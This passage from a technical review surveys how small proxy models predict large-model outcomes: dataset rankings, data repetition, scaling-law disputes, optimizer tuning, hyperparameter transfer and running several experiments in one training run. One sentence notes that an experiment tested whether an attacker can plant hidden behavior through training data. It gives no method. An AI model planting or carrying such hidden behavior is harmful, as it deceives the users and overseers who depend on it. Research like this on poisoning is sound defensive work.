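where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training text lowers the held-out loss, and b reflects the loss's curvature. Leaving aside the noise from random batches, the first term decides which of two datasets is better if

η ≪ 2|a₁ − a₂| / |b₁ − b₂|

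so datasets with similar values of a require an especially low learning rate.

For the remedy to work, ranking datasets by a must also give the same order in small and large models, and this order must match the ranking of the large models after tuning. Wang and colleagues tested both conditions by adding up a over the first 2,000 steps for models with 125 million and 774 million parameters. At low learning rates, the two models' rankings of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's values also had a correlation of about 0.88 with the ranking of the tuned large models, even at learning rates where its loss predicted that ranking poorly.

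They also prove a version of the claim for random-feature models, simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. The proof doesn't cover transformers, and the infinitely wide network is only an analogy for a large, tuned language model.

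The 23 datasets included existing corpora, different mixtures of sources, and different strengths of filtering and deduplication. At standard learning rates, the rankings from three types of small model each had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from tuned models with 774 million parameters. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types. For one type, it rose above 0.95 when the larger models had 1 billion parameters. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs of datasets are in the right order, close to the figure of Magnusson and colleagues, and 0.95 means about 90%.

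At low learning rates, results also vary less between seeds, and for one small model the ranking of datasets was already reliable after about a quarter of the training steps. But a model trained this way has learned very little, so the size of its lead over a model trained on other data is a poor guide to the compute multiplier that a better dataset would bring.

Wang and colleagues took their held-out text from the Pile, a 2020 collection of many kinds of writing. This choice favors training data that resembles the Pile, and ten of their 23 datasets were variations on it. Their rankings also improved on most benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile is unlikely to explain the whole result. They did not test data that a model sees more than once.

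### A shared baseline

Nezhurina and colleagues trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets, using the same training recipe for each. They define a controlled comparison as one between two runs that have the same model size and number of tokens and differ only in the dataset.

They warn that keeping a component fixed does not make it neutral. Their tokenizer may split some kinds of text more efficiently than others, and they tuned their settings on only two corpora, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. When they checked those settings in models with 1.7 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu beat C4 by 3.5 points under Hugging Face's recipe but by 1.9 points under theirs. These are single runs, so chance may account for some of the difference between the recipes.

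Anyone with a new corpus can train a model on it in the same way and compare the result with nine existing baselines. Training the largest model on 300 billion tokens takes about 2,900 H100-hours, or $5,700 at $2 an hour, so reusing all nine baselines saves roughly $50,000 per study.

The order of six established corpora barely changed with model size, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 1 between sizes. But MixtureVitae, a mostly permissively licensed dataset with a large share of mathematics, code and instructions, rose from eighth with the smallest models to seventh, fifth and then fourth as model size increased, so a developer who had tested only the smallest size would have dismissed it.

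The rise depends heavily on two of the eleven benchmarks. At the largest size, MixtureVitae scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while FineWeb-Edu scored 26% and 21%, about the same as guessing. On the other nine benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu averaged 64% and MixtureVitae 59%. Without CommonsenseQA, MixtureVitae would fall from fourth place to seventh. The smallest models may have been too weak for these two tests to measure what they had learned from the data.

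### Different tests, different winners

Sometimes neither dataset is better overall. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with BabyLM, a collection that includes dialogue, speech to children and simple Wikipedia articles. They trained ten pairs of models on matched budgets of 10 or 37 million words and repeated each pair with a second seed. The models in each pair had the same architecture and training procedure.

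The models trained on BabyLM won all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Those trained on *Britannica* won 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking, in which a model reads about objects moving between boxes and picks the correct description of the result. A developer who used only one of these tests would wrongly conclude that one dataset was clearly better overall.

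The grammar result is much more stable than the Entity Tracking result. BabyLM yielded 37% more tokens for the same number of words, but its models still led on grammar when Vaira and colleagues shortened their training to match. On Entity Tracking, *Britannica* led by 22 points with one seed and 17 with the other for one small model that also learned from larger models' predictions. For the same model trained without those predictions, *Britannica* led by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6 with the other. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long, formal articles resemble the test's descriptions more than short dialogue does, but the two corpora differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm that.

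### Why rankings might reverse at larger scale

The data that works best in a small proxy run may not work best in the large final run, because the final run has more parameters, may repeat scarce text, and often continues far past the compute-optimal point.

Repetition matters because strict filters leave less text. Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool of 10 trillion tokens. A proxy trained on 15 billion tokens doesn't have to repeat any documents, with or without the filter. A final run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the filtered text 15 times but the whole pool only one and a half times. Earlier research suggests that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes, and that further passes help less and less. The filtered data could therefore do better than the whole pool in every proxy comparison but worse in the final run.

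In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this by mixing web pages with a small, high-quality corpus and looking for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the high-quality source. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a corpus of 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, the best share of web pages in runs a sixteenth of the full training length was off by 85 percentage points. The best mixture was therefore at least 85% Wikipedia in the short runs, but at most 15% in the full-length run.

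Their solution is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If a run of T tokens draws a share h of them from a corpus of n tokens, it goes through that corpus Th/n times. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this number unchanged. This correction reduced the error from 0.85 to 0.10. Zhou and colleagues got about the same accuracy without it by training for two short lengths and extrapolating, but this took 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single corrected run did worse than an uncorrected one.

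The best number of passes also depends on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated a 100-million-token corpus of mathematics and code, keeping it at 80% of the training text. At 50 million parameters, 16 passes gave a slightly lower loss than 8, but 8 passes gave a loss 0.10 lower at 80 million parameters and about 0.5 lower at 520 million. At the largest size, 8 passes gave the lower loss in all 12 pairs of runs with the same seed. A likely reason is that larger models memorize a small corpus sooner. However, more passes also meant longer training, and every size used the same learning rate.

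Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to choose a shortlist rather than a single winner. They used models with 35 to 80 million parameters to estimate how well each number of passes would work at a larger size, and kept the three most promising. On two other corpora (medical papers and court decisions), the shortlist included the best of the seven options at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Testing only the shortlist at the largest size would have cut the compute by about two-thirds, even counting the small runs.

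Larger models may also do better with looser filters when no text repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web pages by how closely they resembled benchmark material and trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30%, or on everything. The top 3% worked best below 10²¹ FLOP, the top 10% around 10²² and the top 30% beyond 10²³. Each model trained on its data only once, so repetition can't explain the shift. The paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier text that smaller models can't use.

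Training length appears to have less effect than model size on which data works best. In the same experiments, the shift toward looser filters was much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained on more tokens. Wang and colleagues varied training length from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, and low-learning-rate proxies still ranked the 14 datasets much as the tuned larger models did, with correlations above 0.85. The three best corpora in the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues kept their order when training went from 300 billion to 1 trillion tokens, or nearly 600 per parameter. None of these tests of longer training used a model with more than 2 billion parameters or repeated data heavily.

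*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies training with plentiful compute and scarce data. Large models that trained for long enough did best with no filter, and even benefited from documents with shuffled words. In this setting, a strict filter makes models repeat the remaining data more, so the result doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of model size and training length.

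Researchers still disagree about whether the best filter should loosen steadily as compute grows. The 2025 study of benchmark-like pages fitted a rule in which the best share of text to keep grows with the fourth root of compute. Starting from 30% at 10²³ FLOP, this rule implies no filtering above about 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the compute used for frontier models. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after accounting for noise, and attributes the disagreement to the other study's extrapolation. The two studies also used different filters, so each result may hold for its own filter. Testing four strengths of one filter directly at 10²³ FLOP, with three seeds each, would take 12 runs and cost about $1.9 million at 35% utilization.

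## Can small models show which architecture or optimizer is better?

Small models can show which architecture or optimizer is better if researchers tune each one thoroughly and compare them at several model sizes. Otherwise the results can be badly wrong. One such error led developers to make the largest models of the early 2020s several times too big.

### A disagreement over model size

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They described it with two power laws,

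N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a)

where C is the compute, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training tokens. They estimated a at 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. This result influenced the size of GPT-3, which trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Other developers followed.

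Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They got an exponent of about 0.5, which means that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens, and it did better on a wide range of benchmarks.

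The error in the exponent matters more as compute grows. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the recommended model is more than eight times as large with an exponent of 0.73 as with an exponent of 0.5. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the corrected rule was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model.

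Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all runs, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had fallen. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the procedure step by step, using more than 900 runs in total. The table shows the exponent after each step on one of their two datasets.

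| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning rate's decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(The 0.84 is comparable to Kaplan's raw estimate of 0.88. The published 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens per training step.)

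Kaplan's team left the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into predictions, out of its compute count. This understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every size, so the smallest models had barely finished it when their training should have ended. All models also used the same batch size, and the small ones took only a few hundred steps. Hoffmann's explanation was wrong, because learning rate decay made little difference and the final match with Hoffmann's exponent used a constant learning rate.

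All three mistakes distort results most for small models and matter less as models grow, so they changed the slope of the whole curve, and extrapolating it multiplied the error. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) independently traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters in small models, but did not identify the warm-up problem.

Correcting the mistakes was cheap. Porian and colleagues' search for better optimizer settings took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $330 at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, slightly more than the experiment in the last row of the table.

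### Unequal tuning

Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison between two methods. Researchers who propose a new optimizer usually search for its best settings but often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. The measured gain then combines the benefit of the new optimizer with the benefit of the extra tuning.

Papers on new optimizers often claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by tuning AdamW and ten alternatives equally carefully. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of those papers claimed for their own methods.

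Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. They tuned in three stages:

- In six combinations of model size and training length, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped.
- In six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with size or training length.
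- For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values with formulas fitted to the smaller ones. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at this size. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

They then calculated how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to reach each alternative's loss. At a fixed model size, this ratio is also the compute multiplier, ignoring the optimizer's own calculations. No alternative had a ratio above 1.4. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, work on whole matrices of parameters, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Their ratios fell from as much as 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size and the longest training length, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 67.0%.

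Each optimizer needs its own weight decay as well as its own learning rate. The best weight decay was 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, one of the alternatives. Comparing models partway through training can also mislead, because the loss curves of two optimizers may cross as the learning rate falls. A bug can bias even a tuned baseline. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. Sophia gave no significant speed-up in Wen's tests on models below 500 million parameters.

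*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much of one reported gain came from tuning. The method, scaled weight decay, weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. It appeared to have a compute multiplier of 1.52 over ordinary Muon when both used the same settings, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned both. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both, but it hurt ordinary Muon more because the new method weakened it during training. The models were tiny, with 1.9 million active parameters (those used for any one token), but the new method did better in all four pairs of runs with matched seeds, so a small benefit is probably real.

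Besides tuning, optimizer rankings also depend on batch size and on whether runs are given equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two language models and two image classifiers. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues report that a good implementation can cut this overhead to under 10%, so the equal-time result may be due more to the software than to the method. In another benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, where the training signal is noisier and those refinements help more.

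### How much tuning do small models need?

Poor tuning may explain why many researchers consider very small models useless for predicting larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained thousands of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the hyperparameters of each at random. They then fitted the usual scaling law,

L = ε + ζ/N^ι + η/D^κ

in which ε is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They fitted it to the best models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger ones.

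With 4 random configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, a law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The researchers searched widely, varying the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.1 along with six other hyperparameters, so someone who starts near good settings should need fewer trials.

Other choices mattered less. A rough law appeared even without learning rate decay, although adding decay cut the squared prediction error for the largest models by 98%. Different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The apparent conflict with Porian and colleagues arises because they estimated the best model size, while Lourie and colleagues judged how well a law predicted the loss. A counting error can shift the best size considerably while barely affecting the predicted loss.

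An extensive search is affordable at this scale because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and costs about $190 by the cost formula. Training a 4-million-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. All 256 trials together take 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute for the larger model, and cost 80 cents by the same formula.

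The actual cost would be much higher, because such small models leave most of a GPU idle. Lourie and colleagues report that a run at this size takes less than an hour on one GPU, so 256 trials could cost as much as $510 unless several run on the same GPU at once. That is more than the large run, but a university group could still afford it.

Larger models are easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need 37 random trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95% chance of finding one such configuration.

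However, 0.1 bits is a generous margin. If the best loss is about 1 bit per character, 0.1 bits is 10% of it. When loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05), a common estimate for language models, a 10% higher loss is equivalent to training with nearly seven times less compute. Comparing two optimizers that differ by a factor of 1.4 requires much finer tuning than this, even at 134 million parameters.

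Lourie and colleagues also estimated an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which the settings matter near the optimum. If seed noise is negligible, the expected gap between the best of M random trials and the optimum shrinks as

gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

They found that γ falls toward 1 as models grow. They calculated that a level of precision that takes 100 trials when γ is 2 takes 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

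### A test case: where to normalize

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field about three years to settle. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the model's internal values in a stable range. The original 2017 transformer normalized after each processing block (post-norm), but later designs normalized before each block (pre-norm). A 2019 study mostly favored pre-norm but found post-norm better for machine translation with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 explained why pre-norm makes training more stable.

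Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They used the two smaller sizes to fit a curve for each design and the largest to check it. Post-norm got about 510 trials at each of the smaller sizes and pre-norm got 128, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain a poor result for post-norm. The comparison took about as much compute as five runs with 1 billion parameters.

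Pre-norm reached a lower loss than post-norm for the same compute across the tested range. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and many of its configurations gave similarly poor results even at 134 million parameters. The relationship between loss and benchmark accuracy was the same for both designs, so the design with the lower loss also had higher benchmark accuracy.

Extrapolation gave a less certain answer. When each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm. When both shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues favor pre-norm because it did better where the curves are most reliable and was easier to tune. Their judgment is sensible, but they already knew which design the field had chosen, so a question that is still open would be a harder test.

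Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because equal loss implies equal ability only when the training data are the same.

### Carrying settings to larger models

Random search is infeasible for the largest runs. Hyperparameter transfer instead involves tuning a small model and converting its settings for the large one. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization, or µP, which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used to tune language models using small proxy models.

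µP aims to keep each training step's effect on a layer's output the same at every width, where width is the number of values that pass between layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. AdamW changes every weight by an amount close to the learning rate, and these changes tend to add up instead of canceling. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the change in the output, so the learning rate for these weights has to be half as large. A model 16 times as wide needs a sixteenth of the learning rate.

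Suppose a developer wants to try 50 settings for a model that takes 10²³ FLOP to train. At full size, the search would cost about $8 million. A proxy with the same depth but a tenth of the width has roughly a hundredth of the parameters. If it is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, it takes a ten-thousandth of the compute, so 50 trials cost about $800.

The basic method covers only width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate also fell as training got longer, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of steps. If the batch size doesn't change, the full-size run in the example has 100 times as many steps as the proxy, so its learning rate should be divided by a further 4.6. Depth requires another correction. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning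 rate halved between models with 8 and 24 layers without this correction, but hardly changed with it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that researchers also adjust weight decay, because µP works mainly in the early stages of training.

For a fair comparison, researchers must convert settings from small to large models separately for each architecture or optimizer. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), for example, tuned the learning rate separately for three architectures with 0.5 million parameters each, then checked on wider models that the best value stayed the same. Optimizers can also need different rules for scaling the learning rate with width. Muon controls the overall size of its change to each matrix, so its learning rate doesn't need to fall with width if a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would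 make the learning rate far too low in wide models.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why the reported advantage of Muon and similar optimizers often shrinks as models grow. They derived conversion rules for each optimizer and trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a compute multiplier of about 1.4 over AdamW across this range. The advantage quickly disappeared when the researchers scaled the settings incorrectly.

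This challenges the decline that Wen and colleagues reported, but doesn't refute it. They searched directly for Muon's best settings at up to 520 million parameters, and by that size its advantage had already fallen to about 1.3. The steeper drop, to 1.1, came at 1.2 billion parameters, where they predicted the settings and had checked the predictions only for AdamW, so Muon may have been less well tuned. The studies also used different data and training lengths, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make the results hard to reconcile fully. A direct search for both optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters would help resolve the disagreement. With 20 trials per optimizer, each at 20 tokens per parameter, it would cost about $11,000.

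### Gains that change with scale

To find out whether a gain will grow or shrink, researchers have to train each arm at several sizes and fit a curve to each. In the simplest case, both arms have the same irreducible loss E, and the curves are

old: L = E + A·C^(−α)

new: L = E + B·C^(−β)

To find the compute multiplier, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the old method needs to match the new one at compute C. Dividing the result by C gives

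multiplier = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. For example, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted a curve without an irreducible loss for each of three optimizers and found exponents of about 0.05 for all three. At a fixed target loss, Muon had a multiplier of 1.55 over AdamW, and a modified Muon had 2.01.

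Small differences in the exponents have large effects. Suppose α is 0.050 and β is 0.055, and the methods tie at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new method's multiplier then grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If β is 0.045 instead, a new method with a multiplier of 1.4 at 10¹⁹ FLOP loses its lead at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher who tested only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss the new method's advantage in the first case and, in the second, choose the wrong method for runs above 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

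Detecting such a difference requires accurate measurements. If the two arms have exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, the ratio of their reducible losses changes by only 2.3% between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Poor tuning can easily cause an error of that size. The new method's advantage appears to shrink with scale if the baseline is badly tuned at the small end, and to grow if it is badly tuned at the large end.

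In Xin's experiments, tuning appeared to reverse the trend in the gain from scaled weight decay. With shared settings, the gain shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, because those settings suited the baseline better at larger sizes. After tuning, the gain grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte. This growth is less certain than the gain itself, because the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin tested.

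A curve fitted to small, well-tuned models can predict results for much larger ones. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) first trained 435 small models to find good configurations. They then fitted a curve to five runs, which took about 100 GPU-hours in total, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times the compute of the five runs combined. With about ten times as much compute for the fit, they predicted the average benchmark error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point. As with forecasts for datasets, these predictions may still be too imprecise to separate two similar methods.

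Errors also grow as researchers extrapolate further from their data. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate random samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. Measurement errors would still grow even if researchers knew the irreducible loss exactly. By the paper's formula for a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales, a 1% error at 34 million parameters becomes 2.2% at 1 billion and 4% at about 70 billion. If loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), a 4% error in loss is equivalent to a twofold error in compute.

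Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using a few widely spaced model sizes rather than many close together. They also calculate that most trials should go to the smallest models and most of the compute to the largest, but they have not yet tested this plan. For example, a study comparing two optimizers could run 256 trials of each at 4 million parameters, 64 at 34 million, 16 at 134 million and 4 at 1 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter and 35% utilization, the study would cost about $1,700, or perhaps a few thousand dollars including idle GPU time. Applying the result to a 10²⁵ FLOP run would still require extrapolating across a roughly 80,000-fold increase in compute. One extra run per optimizer at 10 billion parameters, with settings transferred from the smaller models, would reduce that to about 800-fold and add $38,000 to the cost.

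## How many questions can one training run answer?

One training run can answer ten or more questions about how particular texts affect a model, because each text can be a tiny share of the training data. It can't compare two architectures or two complete data mixtures, because a run has only one of each. A new run can test some larger changes to the data by starting from a partly trained model instead of from scratch.

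### Ten experiments in one model

Pre-training data is so varied that changing a little of it should affect only a few of a model's abilities. Bordt and Pawelczyk relied on this to run ten experiments at once. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open Ai2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and replaced 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

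In one experiment, artificial grade-school math problems replaced 0.09% of the training text. The model became much better at such problems and solved some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Compared with held-out questions, accuracy was about 1 point higher on questions that appeared 4 times and 19 points higher on questions that appeared 144 times. Other experiments tested how quickly a model forgets a batch of text and whether an attacker can plant hidden behavior through the training data.

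The baseline was Ai2's model, which had the same starting parameters and saw the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments. Ai2 had released its checkpoints, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to train only the last tenth of the baseline. Their main run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ten separate runs would have cost about $58,000.

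Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reached the same conclusions. This is encouraging, but the earlier studies used different models, so the exact sizes of the effects can't be compared, and modest interference between experiments could have gone unnoticed. Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for two of the other five experiments.

The experiments hardly changed the model as a whole. Its held-out loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the baseline, and it answered 55.2% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5%.

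### Do the experiments disturb one another?

The design assumes that the experiments don't interact. If Yᵢ(S) is the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S, then

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) must have the same distribution

for every set T of other experiments. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 full runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a much cheaper test that researchers can do before the main run:

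1. Take a partly trained checkpoint of the baseline and measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
2. Continue training for 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the text. This is a larger share than any experiment had in the main run.
3. Measure all the outcomes again, including those of the other experiments.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat this for each experiment, then once more with all the experiments' data together.
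5. Train for 2,000 steps without any inserted data, measuring the outcomes every 100 steps, to see how much they fluctuate anyway.

If the experiments are independent, each one's data should change its own outcome but leave the others within their usual fluctuation. Inserting all the data together should give about the same results as inserting each experiment's data alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk found both, and they also saw no sign of interference in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To check that the test can detect dependence, they applied it to ten benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points.

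The test uses about 6 billion tokens, or 3% of the main run. It can't detect interactions that build up slowly over a long run, or ones smaller than the usual fluctuation, about 1 point on the math problems for the larger models. It also couldn't include an experiment on memorization that requires certain texts to be absent from the entire run, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them.

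Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the design for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data. A new data mixture changes most of the text and could affect every outcome, so it could interfere with every other experiment in the same run. A new architecture processes every token, so no part of the run can serve as a comparison. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, this design could show what a particular set of math problems contributed to Birch's score, but not the effect of the stricter filtering or the newer architecture.

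### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Researchers can test larger changes to the data by continuing training from the same checkpoint several times, with different data each time. They only have to do the training before that checkpoint once. Developers usually branch near the end of pre-training, during annealing, when they lower the learning rate to zero.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to judge small, specialized datasets. Meta annealed a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. By the cost formula, each test would cost about $3,100 at 35% utilization.

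Ai2 uses shorter tests called microanneals, which show differences between data sources after fewer than 10 billion tokens, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the standard version, in which one branch trains on 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion tokens of web text, and a baseline branch trains on 10 billion tokens of web text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each branch costs about $670 and uses one six-hundredth of the tokens in Olmo 3's main pre-training stage.

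Ai2 ran 80 microanneals to test 25 sources of mathematical text and chose five of the sources. One of them, CraneMath, raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points, and another, MegaMatt, raised it by 13.0. These gains are relative to the model before annealing, so they include the benefit of lowering the learning rate. The 14-point gap between the two sources is more informative, although MegaMatt is the smaller dataset. Sources that help separately may not help together, so Ai2 also ran five rounds of tests on complete 100-billion-token mixtures.

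Researchers can also test branches on harder benchmarks than they can use for small models trained from scratch. *Zyda-2* (2024), which introduced a web dataset, compared data by annealing a 2.7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 3 trillion tokens. The model scored well above chance on MMLU, so its scores reflected changes in the data much more clearly than those of small models trained from scratch.

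Researchers who compare datasets at only one branch length can choose the wrong one. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of medical text by branching from a 7-billion-parameter model. One source was web pages rephrased by a language model, and the other was web pages selected by a filter. Each made up 10% of the training text. The rephrased pages gave better results in short branches, but the filtered pages did better in longer ones, possibly because the rephrased text was less diverse.

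Ostapenko and colleagues therefore recommend training branches of several lengths and fitting a curve for each source. They used up to six lengths, from 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. All six take about twice the compute of the longest alone and cost roughly $10,000 per source. They trained with only one seed per source, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

Some branching studies need to train only one new model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, starting from Ai2's released checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The inserted text replaced 0.135% of the tokens. Ai2's own run, with the same seed and otherwise the same data, served as the control.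 The new run used about an eightieth of the tokens needed to train one such model from scratch, and a from-scratch comparison would have required training two models.

Banaei and colleagues calculated how much more probable each document was under their model than under Ai2's, then subtracted the same figure for its held-out partner. In 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, inserting a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average.

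### The bias of late exposure

Branching measures the effect of data that a model sees late in training. To conclude from this that one dataset is better for all of pre-training, a researcher has to assume that timing doesn't change how the datasets rank.

For some kinds of data, the best share of the training mixture depends on when the data is introduced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied when code entered the mixture, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pre-training, and its share of the mixture, from 10% to 80%. Introducing code early at an 80% share gave the lowest loss on held-out code. When code was introduced late, large shares did harm and smaller ones worked better. A researcher who tested only late branches would therefore have chosen too little code for a run that introduced it early.

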